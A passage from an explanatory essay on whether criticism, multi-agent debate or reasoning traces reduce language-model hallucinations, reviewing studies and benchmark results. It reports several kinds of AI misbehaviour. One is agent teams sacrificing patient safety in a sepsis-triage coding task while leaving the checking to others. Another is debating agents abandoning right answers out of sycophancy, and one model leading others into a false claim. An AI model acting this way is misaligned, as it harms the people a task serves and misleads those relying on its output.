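*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) separates these effects with a version of the choice blindness experiment. After fifteen models stated a preference, the researchers either calmly attributed the opposite preference to them or attributed the right one and pressed them to change it. Models that reliably corrected the false attribution still gave up the same preference under slight pressure. They could tell what they had chosen, unlike the people looking at photographs, who had failed to notice the change. Some models needed their written reasons to notice. Without these, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false attribution 51.7%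 of the time, up from 1.5%.

### Judging a speaker's motives

Epistemic vigilance includes judging how far to trust a speaker as well as what they say. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take a speaker's interests into account. In a guessing game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied less on another player's advice than on an answer they had secretly seen that player give. People do this too, because advice, unlike a private answer, may be meant to mislead.

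A second experiment varied how much the speaker cared about the listener and how much the speaker would earn if the listener took a recommendation. The researchers compared models with people and with a mathematical account of how a rational listener should respond. That account assumes that speakers choose what to recommend by weighing two gains:

value to the speaker = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

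Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (cares only about the listener). A recommendation from a selfish speaker who earns a large commission is weak evidence of the product's quality, because the speaker would have made it even if the product were bad. Models without reasoning training discounted such recommendations much as people did, with correlations above 0.9. Reasoning models matched people less closely, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.87.

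The models did far worse with 300 real sponsored advertisements from YouTube, where their judgements had a correlation below 0.2 with the rational account. Prompting them to think about the speaker's intentions and incentives improved their judgements considerably. Models can therefore be vigilant when a short description makes the motive obvious, but they often fail to be vigilant with ordinary persuasive text. As with "Wait", a prompt brings out an ability the model doesn't use by default.

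### A social habit or missing examples

Tsui attributes the blind spot partly to the people whose answers and preferences developers use to train chatbots. People favour polished answers over ones that contain a mistake and its correction. Answers written by other models also tend to lack corrections, because those models learned from human examples and preferences too.

But polished answers don't show whatever checking their writers did, so they could give rise to the blind spot even if every writer were strict with themselves. This mechanism is different from the selective laziness that Mercier and Sperber describe.

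The blind spot's quick removal also fits a gap in the training data better than a general tendency to be easy on oneself. This is not conclusive, since people can also learn to question their own ideas. A better test would look for the blind spot in base models, using written dialogues in which one of two speakers makes an error and then either continues or hears a reply. If models learned selective laziness from human writing, base models should already correct the error more readily in the other speaker's reply than when the same speaker continues. If post-training on polished answers is responsible, this difference should be small in base models and grow during post-training.

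Missing corrections don't obviously explain why Gemma holds on to an answer only when the answer is presented as its own, or why a label changes a judge's rating of the same selection. These results are the best evidence here that models have learned something like people's attachment to their own claims. But the same Gemma model gave far too much weight to disagreement, so it had not also learned to be strict with other people's claims.

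## Whether discussion between models removes false claims

If a language model supplies only the speaker's half of an exchange, other models could supply the listener's half. If premise 5 is right, false claims should then become rarer. Researchers have tested this since 2023 with multi-agent debate. In most experiments they count right answers on tests, but in a few they count invented facts, which are closer to the hallucinations people encounter in ordinary use.

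### How multi-agent debate works

Most later studies adapt the debate procedure from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023).

1. Several copies of a model, called agents, each answer the question without seeing the other answers.
2. A program pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's conversation and asks for an updated answer.
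3. The program repeats the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

In one example, two agents had to find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent set up the wrong equation and answered 225. The other worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, which makes 595 gems. After reading this, the first agent accepted the 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 a round later.

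Two rounds of debate among three copies of an early ChatGPT model raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% to 81.8%. A vote among three agents without discussion reached 69.0%. On school mathematics, debate scored 85% and the vote 81%, a difference that could easily be chance on 100 problems. The comparison was also unfair to the vote, which used three answers per question while the debate used at least six.

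Du and colleagues also had the agents write short biographies of 524 computer scientists, which ChatGPT compared with facts from Wikipedia. Debate raised the score from 66.0% to 73.8%. The researchers did not compare debate with a vote, because votes between pieces of prose are hard to count. The scoring ignored any reference fact that the biography neither supported nor contradicted, so an agent could improve its score by leaving out a doubtful claim. That would still remove a hallucination, but the agent would not have found the truth.

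### The vote that debate has to beat

Several answers are often better than one even if nobody discusses them. Suppose three models answer independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If the three models always make the same mistakes, the majority answer is only as accurate as a single model's, which is 70%. Real models fall somewhere between these cases, because copies of one model share their training but generate words partly at random.

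To show that discussion helps, an experiment also has to compare it with a vote that uses about as much computation. Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers. A vote among nine independent answers, each with a 70% chance of being right, would be right at least 90% of the time. A debate that reached 85% would beat a single model or a vote among three, but it would be less accurate than the vote among nine, so the discussion would have wasted some of the computation.

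### Debate and voting at similar cost

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven tests, using five copies of a small open model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single model averaged 72%, the best of nine versions of debate 74%, and a vote 77%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. The vote used only the five answers the copies gave before any discussion, so it took much less computation than debate. Debate did slightly better than voting on some individual tests, including medical questions with Qwen.

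They also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model of debate, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When it hears an answer from another agent, it adds 1 to that answer's weight. Take an agent with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so that it is right 70% of the time. It hears from another agent that is equally reliable. With a probability of 0.7, it hears the right answer and its own chance of being right rises to 8/11. Otherwise that chance falls to 7/11. On average, its chance of being right is

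0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 70%

Choi and colleagues prove that discussion doesn't change accuracy on average, over any number of rounds, if the agents are equally reliable and count answers without judging the reasons for them. The argumentative theory is about listeners who do judge reasons, so the proof doesn't show that discussion is useless for them. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, as it would if the models only counted answers.

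*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports a larger comparison using 23 open models. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model.

| Test | One model | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
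| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The last row shows the only difference between debate and voting that is unlikely to be due to chance, and voting did better there. Debate also required processing 3.4 times as many tokens, because the agents had to read one another's answers.

Some earlier results against debate may be partly due to a technical fault that the same researchers found in their own work. Debate transcripts grow with every round, and some became too long for the space the software had set aside. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Debate trailed a comparable vote by 1.8 points before the researchers corrected the fault, and the two were level afterwards.

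The agents changed wrong answers to right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0%, so they did somewhat better than agents that only count how many others give each answer. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams made up of different models, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed about the same for three more rounds. A simple vote over the same number of answers achieved as much.

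Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, gave voting and debate the same limit of 960 generated tokens per question. On questions that require combining several facts, debate beat a vote among three by 43.7% to 40.3% with one small model and lost by 47.0% to 49.0% with another. Even where debate won, the comparison was unequal, because debate used most of its tokens and voting used very few.

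These results count against the social account's prediction that criticism achieves more than repeated answers can. When small open models answer test questions, criticism mostly does no better. The experiments did not include the leading commercial models, which might argue better but would also make too few mistakes on most of these tests to show a difference.

### A direct test of the argumentative theory

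These debates may lack what the theory says a good discussion needs. Pecher complains in his master's dissertation that most researchers use identical models and encourage them to cooperate. He used different models and told each critic to point out hallucinations and bad reasoning, without asking whether it agreed.

In the main experiment, four models of 3 billion to 675 billion parameters answered 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In each of four rounds, every model criticised the other three models' answers and then revised its own. Pecher ran the whole debate three times. The group's scores rose and drew closer together.

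He then removed parts of the procedure. When the models revised their answers alone, their scores hardly changed. When critics wrote about a random subject instead of the answer, the larger models changed little and the smaller ones got worse. Groups of four identical models didn't improve either, whether small, medium or large. So the gain seemed to depend on relevant criticism from models that differed from one another, as the theory predicts.

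A simpler explanation, however, is that the weaker models in a mixed group can improve by copying a strong model's answers without weighing its reasons, whereas four identical models have no stronger model to copy. Using different models was not enough by itself, since a group of four different models with 1 to 3 billion parameters each got worse as the debate went on.

Pecher did not compare debate with a vote. By his formula, each run of the main experiment took 6,800 prompts, while a vote among the four models would have needed only the 400 first answers. Ferreira and colleagues compared the two methods using mixed groups. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 88.4% and a vote among nine answers from the same models scored 89.4%. The difference is small, but debate also did worse on a second set of questions. Only teams made up entirely of strong models did slightly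 better by debating. Ferreira's agents read one another's answers but were not told to look for faults, so Pecher's more combative procedure might do better against a vote. Pecher acknowledges that his three repetitions were too few for significance tests.

To see whether good arguments caused the improvement, he read the debates about ten of the 100 questions, chosen at random. He called a criticism valid if it directly supported the right answer. Four models, four rounds and three critics for each revision gave 480 pairs of a criticism and the revision that followed it.

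| | Revised answer right | Revised answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid criticism | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| Invalid criticism | 22.5% | 20.2% |

The revised answer was right about 90% of the time after valid criticism (0.513 / (0.513 + 0.060)) and about 53% of the time after invalid criticism (0.225 / (0.225 + 0.202)). Models seem to have followed good arguments and resisted many bad ones.

But a gap like this could appear even if criticism had no effect, because critics and the models they criticise both do better on easy questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, and that on these 90% of criticisms are valid and 95% of answers are right. On the hard half, 30% of criticisms are valid and 40% of answers are right. If criticism has no effect, answers will be right 81% of the time after valid criticism and 47% of the time after invalid criticism. Many of the answers in this sample were right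 before any criticism, so a better test would look only at the ones that were wrong and count how many changed.

Pecher also looked for selective laziness by comparing the debate with solo revision on the same ten questions. He reports 18 more right answers in the debate, but the figures in his table add up to 16, and 2 of those come from the first answers, given before any debate. The other 14 are spread over 160 revisions. The largest model gave 7 fewer right answers in the debate. Even a larger gain would not show selective laziness, because the models never judged the same argument both as their own and as another's.

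### Facts that argument cannot supply

One of the ten questions is more informative than the averages. It asks for the exact words the Queen says to her mirror in Disney's 1937 film Snow White. She begins "Magic mirror on the wall", but three of the four options begin with the familiar "Mirror, mirror". The models could not settle this by argument. According to Pecher, they talked past one another because the answer depends on memory rather than reasoning.

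Another question is when one should watch out for vampires. Nemotron, one of the medium-sized models, first chose the full moon. Critics replied that folklore links the full moon to werewolves, and two of them pointed to the option that vampires aren't real. Nemotron switched to that option and kept the folklore as background. Its first answer shows that it already had the information that vampires are imaginary but had misinterpreted the question, and discussion helped it use that information.

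An earlier method, in which a single model argues for and against every possible answer, has the same limit. *Let's Argue Both Sides* concludes that such techniques help only when a question needs further reasoning. It also suggests that when a capable model already has enough information to answer, arguing for the wrong option may lead it to make a mistake.

The question of Adam Kalai's birthday is like that of the Queen's words, but harder, because there is no list of options containing the answer. Suppose three copies of DeepSeek-V3 debate, each proposing one of the three dates the model gave. A critic can ask where a date came from and point out that at most one of the three is right. But if nothing in the models' training favours one date over another, whichever date they agree on will still be a guess.

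Discussion between three copies of a model could usefully reveal that all three are guessing a birthday, but a program can detect that by comparing their first answers. If each copy picks one of 365 dates at random, at least two will agree only 0.8% of the time. Requiring the group to abstain unless at least two copies agree would therefore block almost every invented birthday. The rule would work less well if the model favoured one date. If each copy answered 1 January 30% of the time, at least two would agree on that date 22% of the time.

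Discussion can hide the disagreement that warns of a false claim. Du and colleagues found that when copies of a model gave different versions of a fact, they quickly settled on one. That version was more accurate on average, but it was sometimes false, and the agents would still affirm it confidently. In other cases they dropped the disputed fact, which is the better outcome. A reader who sees only the final text can't tell whether the agents agreed on a fact from the start or only after discussion.

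The biography results in the larger comparison are consistent with this. Ferreira and colleagues had models write about 40 computer scientists and had other models check each claim against a reference article. Among the claims that the article supported or contradicted, 54.6% were correct when a model wrote alone and 55.6% after a debate. Nine independent biographies scored 64.6%, but this doesn't show that voting removes false claims, because the researchers pooled all the claims from the nine texts before scoring them. One of the smallest models, LFM2.5-1.2B, had the highest score of all when writing alone, at 87.3%. The researchers say this is partly because models in its family readily declined to write about people they didn't know.

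A group of different models may include one that has learned the missing fact. Pooling their answers helps on knowledge questions, and some teams of weaker models beat their best member by 10 points or more. Voting produced these gains at least as well as debate did. If one model has learned a person's birthday and the other two give guesses, no argument can show which answer is right, so the group can rely only on the first model's confidence or record. A critic that could look up the date would add a new fact to the discussion.

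### Right answers lost and errors shared

Discussion can also make a group less accurate. In Pecher's debates, a majority that agreed on a wrong answer often led a model that had started out right to switch to the wrong answer. Debate also produced new false claims. When asked whether they were human, all the models correctly said no. On a few occasions, however, Qwen3 Coder gradually convinced the others that Mistral Large, another participant, was a Qwen model, although the transcript clearly labelled it as Mistral.

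Choi and colleagues measured the effect of such losses by using the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers. With five rounds of debate, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 71% to 83%, compared with 77% for voting. Real users don't have the answer key, and a practical substitute, in which agents keep an answer that the majority shares, reached only 75%. Agents evidently find many right answers during a debate but often abandon them. Sycophancy is a likely reason, and Du's team found that prompts which made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

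Hu and colleagues compared a debate between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B with a vote among three separate answers on each of 300 questions. Their results show how often debate corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Answers in the vote | Questions | Wrong votes that debate corrected | Right votes that debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
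| All three the same | 127 | 17 of 61 | 18 of 66 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 of 56 | 17 of 43 |
| All different | 74 | 16 of 62 | 2 of 12 |

Debate brought a clear gain only where all three answers differed. Mercier and Sperber would expect this, since discussion needs disagreement. But debate corrected about a quarter of the wrong answers in every row, so disagreement did not make it better at finding the truth. The gain was clear where all three differed because there were very few right answers for debate to change to wrong ones. The researchers conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe rather than where it is useful. The debaters also wrote fresh answers, so some of the corrections may be due more to a second attempt than to the discussion.

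The first row also shows that copies of a model often make the same errors. All three answers agreed on 127 questions, and 61 of those answers were wrong. Independent guessers would rarely choose the same wrong answer to an open question, but copies of one model have learned the same misconceptions and tend to misread a question in the same way. A vote can't reveal a shared error, and a debate can only if an agent begins to doubt the shared answer.

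Ferreira and colleagues found that teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. This is some of the best evidence that differing views improve discussion between models, as they do between people. Mixing models still didn't give debate an advantage over voting, because voting also benefits when models make different errors.

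### When agents leave the checking to others

In all these debates, every agent answers the same question. Companies increasingly use teams of agents that divide up a task, and such a team may have an agent called a critic even though no agent checks the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager gave parts of a job to eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model.

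One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test had 100 patients, and a program had to treat at least 27 of them to catch 95% of cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445.

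Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models and 5 points or less with two less capable ones. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Each agent did its own part and left the safety of the whole program to the others. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help because others are present.

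Adding reviewers did not consistently bring teams back to the level of a single agent, whether each programmer had a reviewer, the programmers reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to look specifically for safety problems did not consistently do so either, and a group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it.

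The study measured choices between two goals, not false statements, so it can't show how often a team would let a hallucination through. On a second job, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that adding a critic is enough. The reviewers could object, but this often made little difference. The safety lead also had a duty to check the finished work and the authority to correct it.

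## Whether a reasoning model can supply its own critic

Premise 4 is that people use models with nobody arguing back. But a reasoning model's trace often contains questions, doubts and corrections, so one model may do some of the work that critics do in a group.

### How rewarding right answers lengthens the trace

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program, rather than a reward model, checks the final answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the full text of the successful attempts more likely, including the reasoning trace. Developers therefore don't have to directly reward the model for checking its own work or for writing longer traces.

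Suppose a model solves 40% of problems at the first try. In some attempts it also checks its result, which catches half of its wrong answers and never rejects a right one. If a fresh try is again right 40% of the time, the attempts with a check succeed in

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 52%

of cases. They earn the reward more often, so checking becomes more common and the traces grow longer.

The same method helps very little with Adam Kalai's birthday if the date was missing from the training text. A guess is right one time in 365. Even a check that somehow caught half of the wrong dates would raise the success rate only from 0.27% to 0.41%.

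### Conversation inside a trace

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim and colleagues examined how closely reasoning traces resemble a discussion. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which are ordinary chatbots from the same families. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count how often each trace contained a question and its answer, a shift in perspective, a conflict between perspectives or a reconciliation of them.

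Most of these behaviours were more common in the reasoning models' traces, even after the researchers controlled for the problem and trace length. The share of traces containing more than one question and answer was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 46 points higher for QwQ-32B than for its counterpart. The differences were 21 and 38 points for shifts of perspective, and 19 and 34 points for reconciliation. Most of these behaviours were also more common on harder problems. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained an objection to its own assumption that a molecule was benzene, while DeepSeek-V3's contained no objections and ended with a wrong answer, described as "a reasonable estimate".

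Gemini's labels agreed fairly well with a human rater's. The researchers also removed the speakers' names from 1,196 real debates and asked Gemini who had said what. It assigned 82% of the text correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But all these debates had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't measure how often Gemini would find several voices in something one person wrote. The definitions are also so broad that "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, although someone checking a sum alone might write the same thing.

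### Making a model more conversational

To test whether this style helps, Kim's team altered the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a tool that separates the activity into 32,768 features and chose one that responds to words such as "Oh!" in conversation. They then gave the model 1,024 puzzles from Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while pushing the activity in the opposite direction lowered it to 23.8%.

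This is better evidence than a count of behaviours, because the researchers changed a feature of the model and accuracy changed with it. However, the result concerns one feature of one small model. Randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than randomly chosen features unrelated to conversation. Anything that makes a model try more combinations also helps on Countdown, and the accuracy figures are not adjusted for longer traces.

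The intervention also affected the computation behind every word, so it can't show that the written objections themselves improved the answers. The researchers estimated that visible strategies, such as testing a result or working backwards from the target, accounted for a little over a fifth of the effect.

### Learning to argue without a reward for arguing

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, with 90% of the reward for the right answer and 10% for the correct format. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts of perspective became more frequent, although the model wasn't rewarded for them, and by step 120 the word "we" was appearing in the traces. Reconciliation hardly increased. Shifts of perspective became rarer after about step 160, as the model began to find answers with fewer changes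 of approach.

The model had presumably learned these habits from the questions and objections in its pretraining text, and the reward led it to use them more. This supports the narrow form of premise 3.

To compare dialogue with monologue, the researchers then trained some models on 500 dialogues in which invented characters solved Countdown puzzles together, and others on single-voice solutions to the same puzzles. Both kinds of model then went through reward training. After 40 steps, the dialogue models reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue models 28%. With a small Llama model, accuracy after 150 steps was 40% with dialogue and 18% with monologue. Kim's team says both that dialogue leads to higher final accuracy and that the two kinds of model eventually converge, so the safer conclusion is that dialogue speeds up learning.

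The dialogues may have helped because they contained mistakes and corrections, rather than because they had more than one speaker. In the published samples, one character's attempt falls short of the target and another says, "Wait, let me recalculate", while the monologue goes straight to the right answer and confirms it. Tsui's experiments showed that traces containing corrections can teach a model to correct itself. A better control would be a monologue with the same mistakes and corrections as the dialogue.

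The test closest to hallucination used political claims rated by the fact-checker PolitiFact. Models that had practised on Countdown dialogues learned to tell true headlines from fabricated ones faster than models without that practice. But the researchers didn't compare them with models that had practised on monologues, so worked examples in any format might have helped. The test also asked models to judge other people's claims, and success at that doesn't show that a model will invent fewer facts in its own answers.

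### How much the written steps matter

A trace can be full of objections that have little effect on the answer. In a 2025 study of open reasoning models, described in Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in the traces had minimal influence on answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace, though the researchers had trained the models to use them.

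Subbarao Kambhampati, whose laboratory replaced correct traces with irrelevant ones, compares a trace to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where related words may help but it hardly matters which ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, saying the company's models reason as a human would. In May 2026 one of them solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and Bubeck says its reasoning is in the trace. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of it. Like Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the company keeps raw traces private, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on the newest systems.

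Kambhampati's comparison fits how models answer factual questions. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used models whose reasoning they could switch on or off. In one test, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original's length.

| Text before the answer | Right answers, SimpleQA Verified | Right answers, EntityQuestions |
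|---|---|---|
| None (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own trace | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Most of the improvement on a single attempt remained when the model's reasoning was just a filler sentence repeated over and over. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation mattered and not just the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, results got worse again when the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

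The related facts the model listed while reasoning also helped it answer. Without reasoning, it gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the earlier kings and then named the tenth correctly. It also named him correctly when the researchers switched reasoning off and supplied the earlier kings, but not when they supplied filler of the same length. The traces mostly listed possible answers and related facts and rarely contained step-by-step argument, so they look more like a memory search than a debate.

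### Facts a model has stored and facts it lacks

Searching can help because models store many facts that they fail to produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, including two that asked for it in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

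GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33% of them. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not recalled without it. A model can thus correct many factual errors without a critic. But the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour as training text. Reasoning can't retrieve a fact the model never stored, such as a stranger's birthday.

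The trace can also introduce new errors. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check the facts stated in each trace. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but some of the gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. They did not insert the false facts themselves, so something else about those traces could still explain the remaining gap.

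Training can make such errors last. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tracks false statements that models made in their traces while learning to answer knowledge questions. Recall of reinforced statements rose by 4.83% on average, compared with 0.17% for those that received no training signal. Rewarding a hallucination also made the model 7.23% less likely, on average, to abstain from it later.

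The models even memorised false facts that they retracted immediately. A retraction in a trace therefore differs from a good objection in a conversation, which can stop people from believing a claim. The reward in this kind of training applies to the whole attempt, so it can strengthen the false sentence along with its retraction.

### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

The system card, or safety report, for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, April 2025) compares them with the earlier o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last column below is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

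| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

OpenAI said that o3 made both more right claims and more wrong ones because it made more claims overall. This explains only part of the result, because o3 was also wrong on a larger share of the PersonQA questions it answered, 36% against 25% for o1. But the comparison can't show that reasoning causes hallucination, because o1 is a reasoning model too. The results for o4-mini partly reflect its size, since smaller models store less factual knowledge.

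Comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones are also hard to interpret, because the models usually differ in their training data and rewards. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, searched 58 sources for a case in which one change improved a model's reasoning and made its factual claims less reliable while everything else stayed the same. They found none, which leaves the question open.

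How a reasoning model is trained seems to affect how much it hallucinates. In one study that Yu's team discuss, all four models that learned from example answers before reinforcement learning improved on two factual tests. Most of the models trained by reinforcement learning alone, or on another model's outputs, got worse on both. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a conflicting study, in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even in models that had first trained on examples.

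Comparing the same model at different reasoning settings avoids many of these problems. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against an artificial world whose contents the researchers control. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases both with reasoning off and at its highest setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to 8.1%, largely because its errors on causal questions rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. If the reasoning trace contained an effective critic, more reasoning should have reduced these errors.

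*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, but giving a model more room to reason did not increase the rate. Reasoning models were more likely to abstain when asked whether the thing existed, but they failed more often on the other types of prompt. Perhaps they can check a claim but do so only when the question invites doubt.

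### Current results on factual recall

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of recall across many subjects. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

Scores rose quickly in 2026. GPT-6 Astra first led the Artificial Analysis board with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.2 leads a later version of the board with 67. The other columns here can be calculated from the published accuracy and index, apart from rounding.

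| Model and reasoning effort | Index | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 64 | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 65 | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1, mostly by getting more questions right rather than abstaining more. Extra reasoning made only a small difference. Of the questions it did not get right at maximum effort, Fable 5.2 answered about 57% wrongly, down from about 73% for Fable 5.1. The best model on this test therefore still guesses more often than it abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

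Artificial Analysis calls this last proportion the hallucination rate and ranks models by it separately. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the newer board, and *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) describes it as the least likely to hallucinate. But a model can have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning, had the lowest rate on the earlier board, at 1%. A model can score that well by declining nearly every question it can't answer, so learning to abstain doesn't require an internal debate.

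Developers' own tests also show improvement. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 Terra reduced factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% on the company's internal benchmarks, according to *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026). At low reasoning effort, about one response in six still contained an error. OpenAI chose the questions, so these percentages are not comparable with those from AA-Omniscience.

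### What search adds

A search can supply a fact that neither the model nor its critics have learned. Blake also cites a study by the marketing agency First Page Sage, in which web search combined with extended reasoning brought hallucination down to 8.6%. This figure doesn't show how much search contributed on its own. Merely telling the model to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%.

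Gekhman's team separated some of these effects by using search as a critic of finished traces. They simulated a system that writes many traces and answers from only some of them. Keeping only traces that stated facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and also requiring those facts to pass the search check raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the corresponding figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. The search check therefore added only about one percentage point to the gain from choosing traces that stated facts. The team applied it only to supporting facts, although a search could often have settled the final answer directly.

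### An internal discussion or a trained habit

A defender of the social account can treat these traces as confirmation. The philosopher George Herbert Mead described thought as a conversation people learn to hold with themselves. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children first talk to other people, then aloud to themselves, and finally think in silent inner speech. On this reading, a reasoning model has internalized the discussion in human text and reasons better because it now supplies its own critic. Kim and colleagues cite Mead and similar theorists, but don't decide whether a trace is a simulated group or a single mind simulating one.

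The analogy with Vygotsky is incomplete, because a base model has read conversations but never taken part in one. There is also a simpler explanation for the questions and objections. Any search for an answer has to propose possibilities, test them and reject some, and a model trained on human text will describe these steps in the words people use. Researchers could test the two explanations by removing dialogue from a model's pretraining text and then rewarding it for right answers. If its traces still developed the same pattern of proposals and objections, the pattern would come more from the problems than from human conversation.

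On the opposing reading, these models undermine premise 4 because training has taught a lone speaker to check itself. This is hard to deny for mathematics, where the same model can propose a step and find the flaw in it. Mercier and Sperber think checking one's own reasoning goes against people's natural inclination, but Kim's base model learned to do it within a few hundred training steps, with no listener and no reward for criticism.

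A defender of the argument can answer that the critic was only moved to an earlier stage, because a program with the right answers marked every attempt during training. But that program only had to recognise a right answer. It never weighed a reason or raised an objection, so it did much less than a listener does in the argumentative theory.
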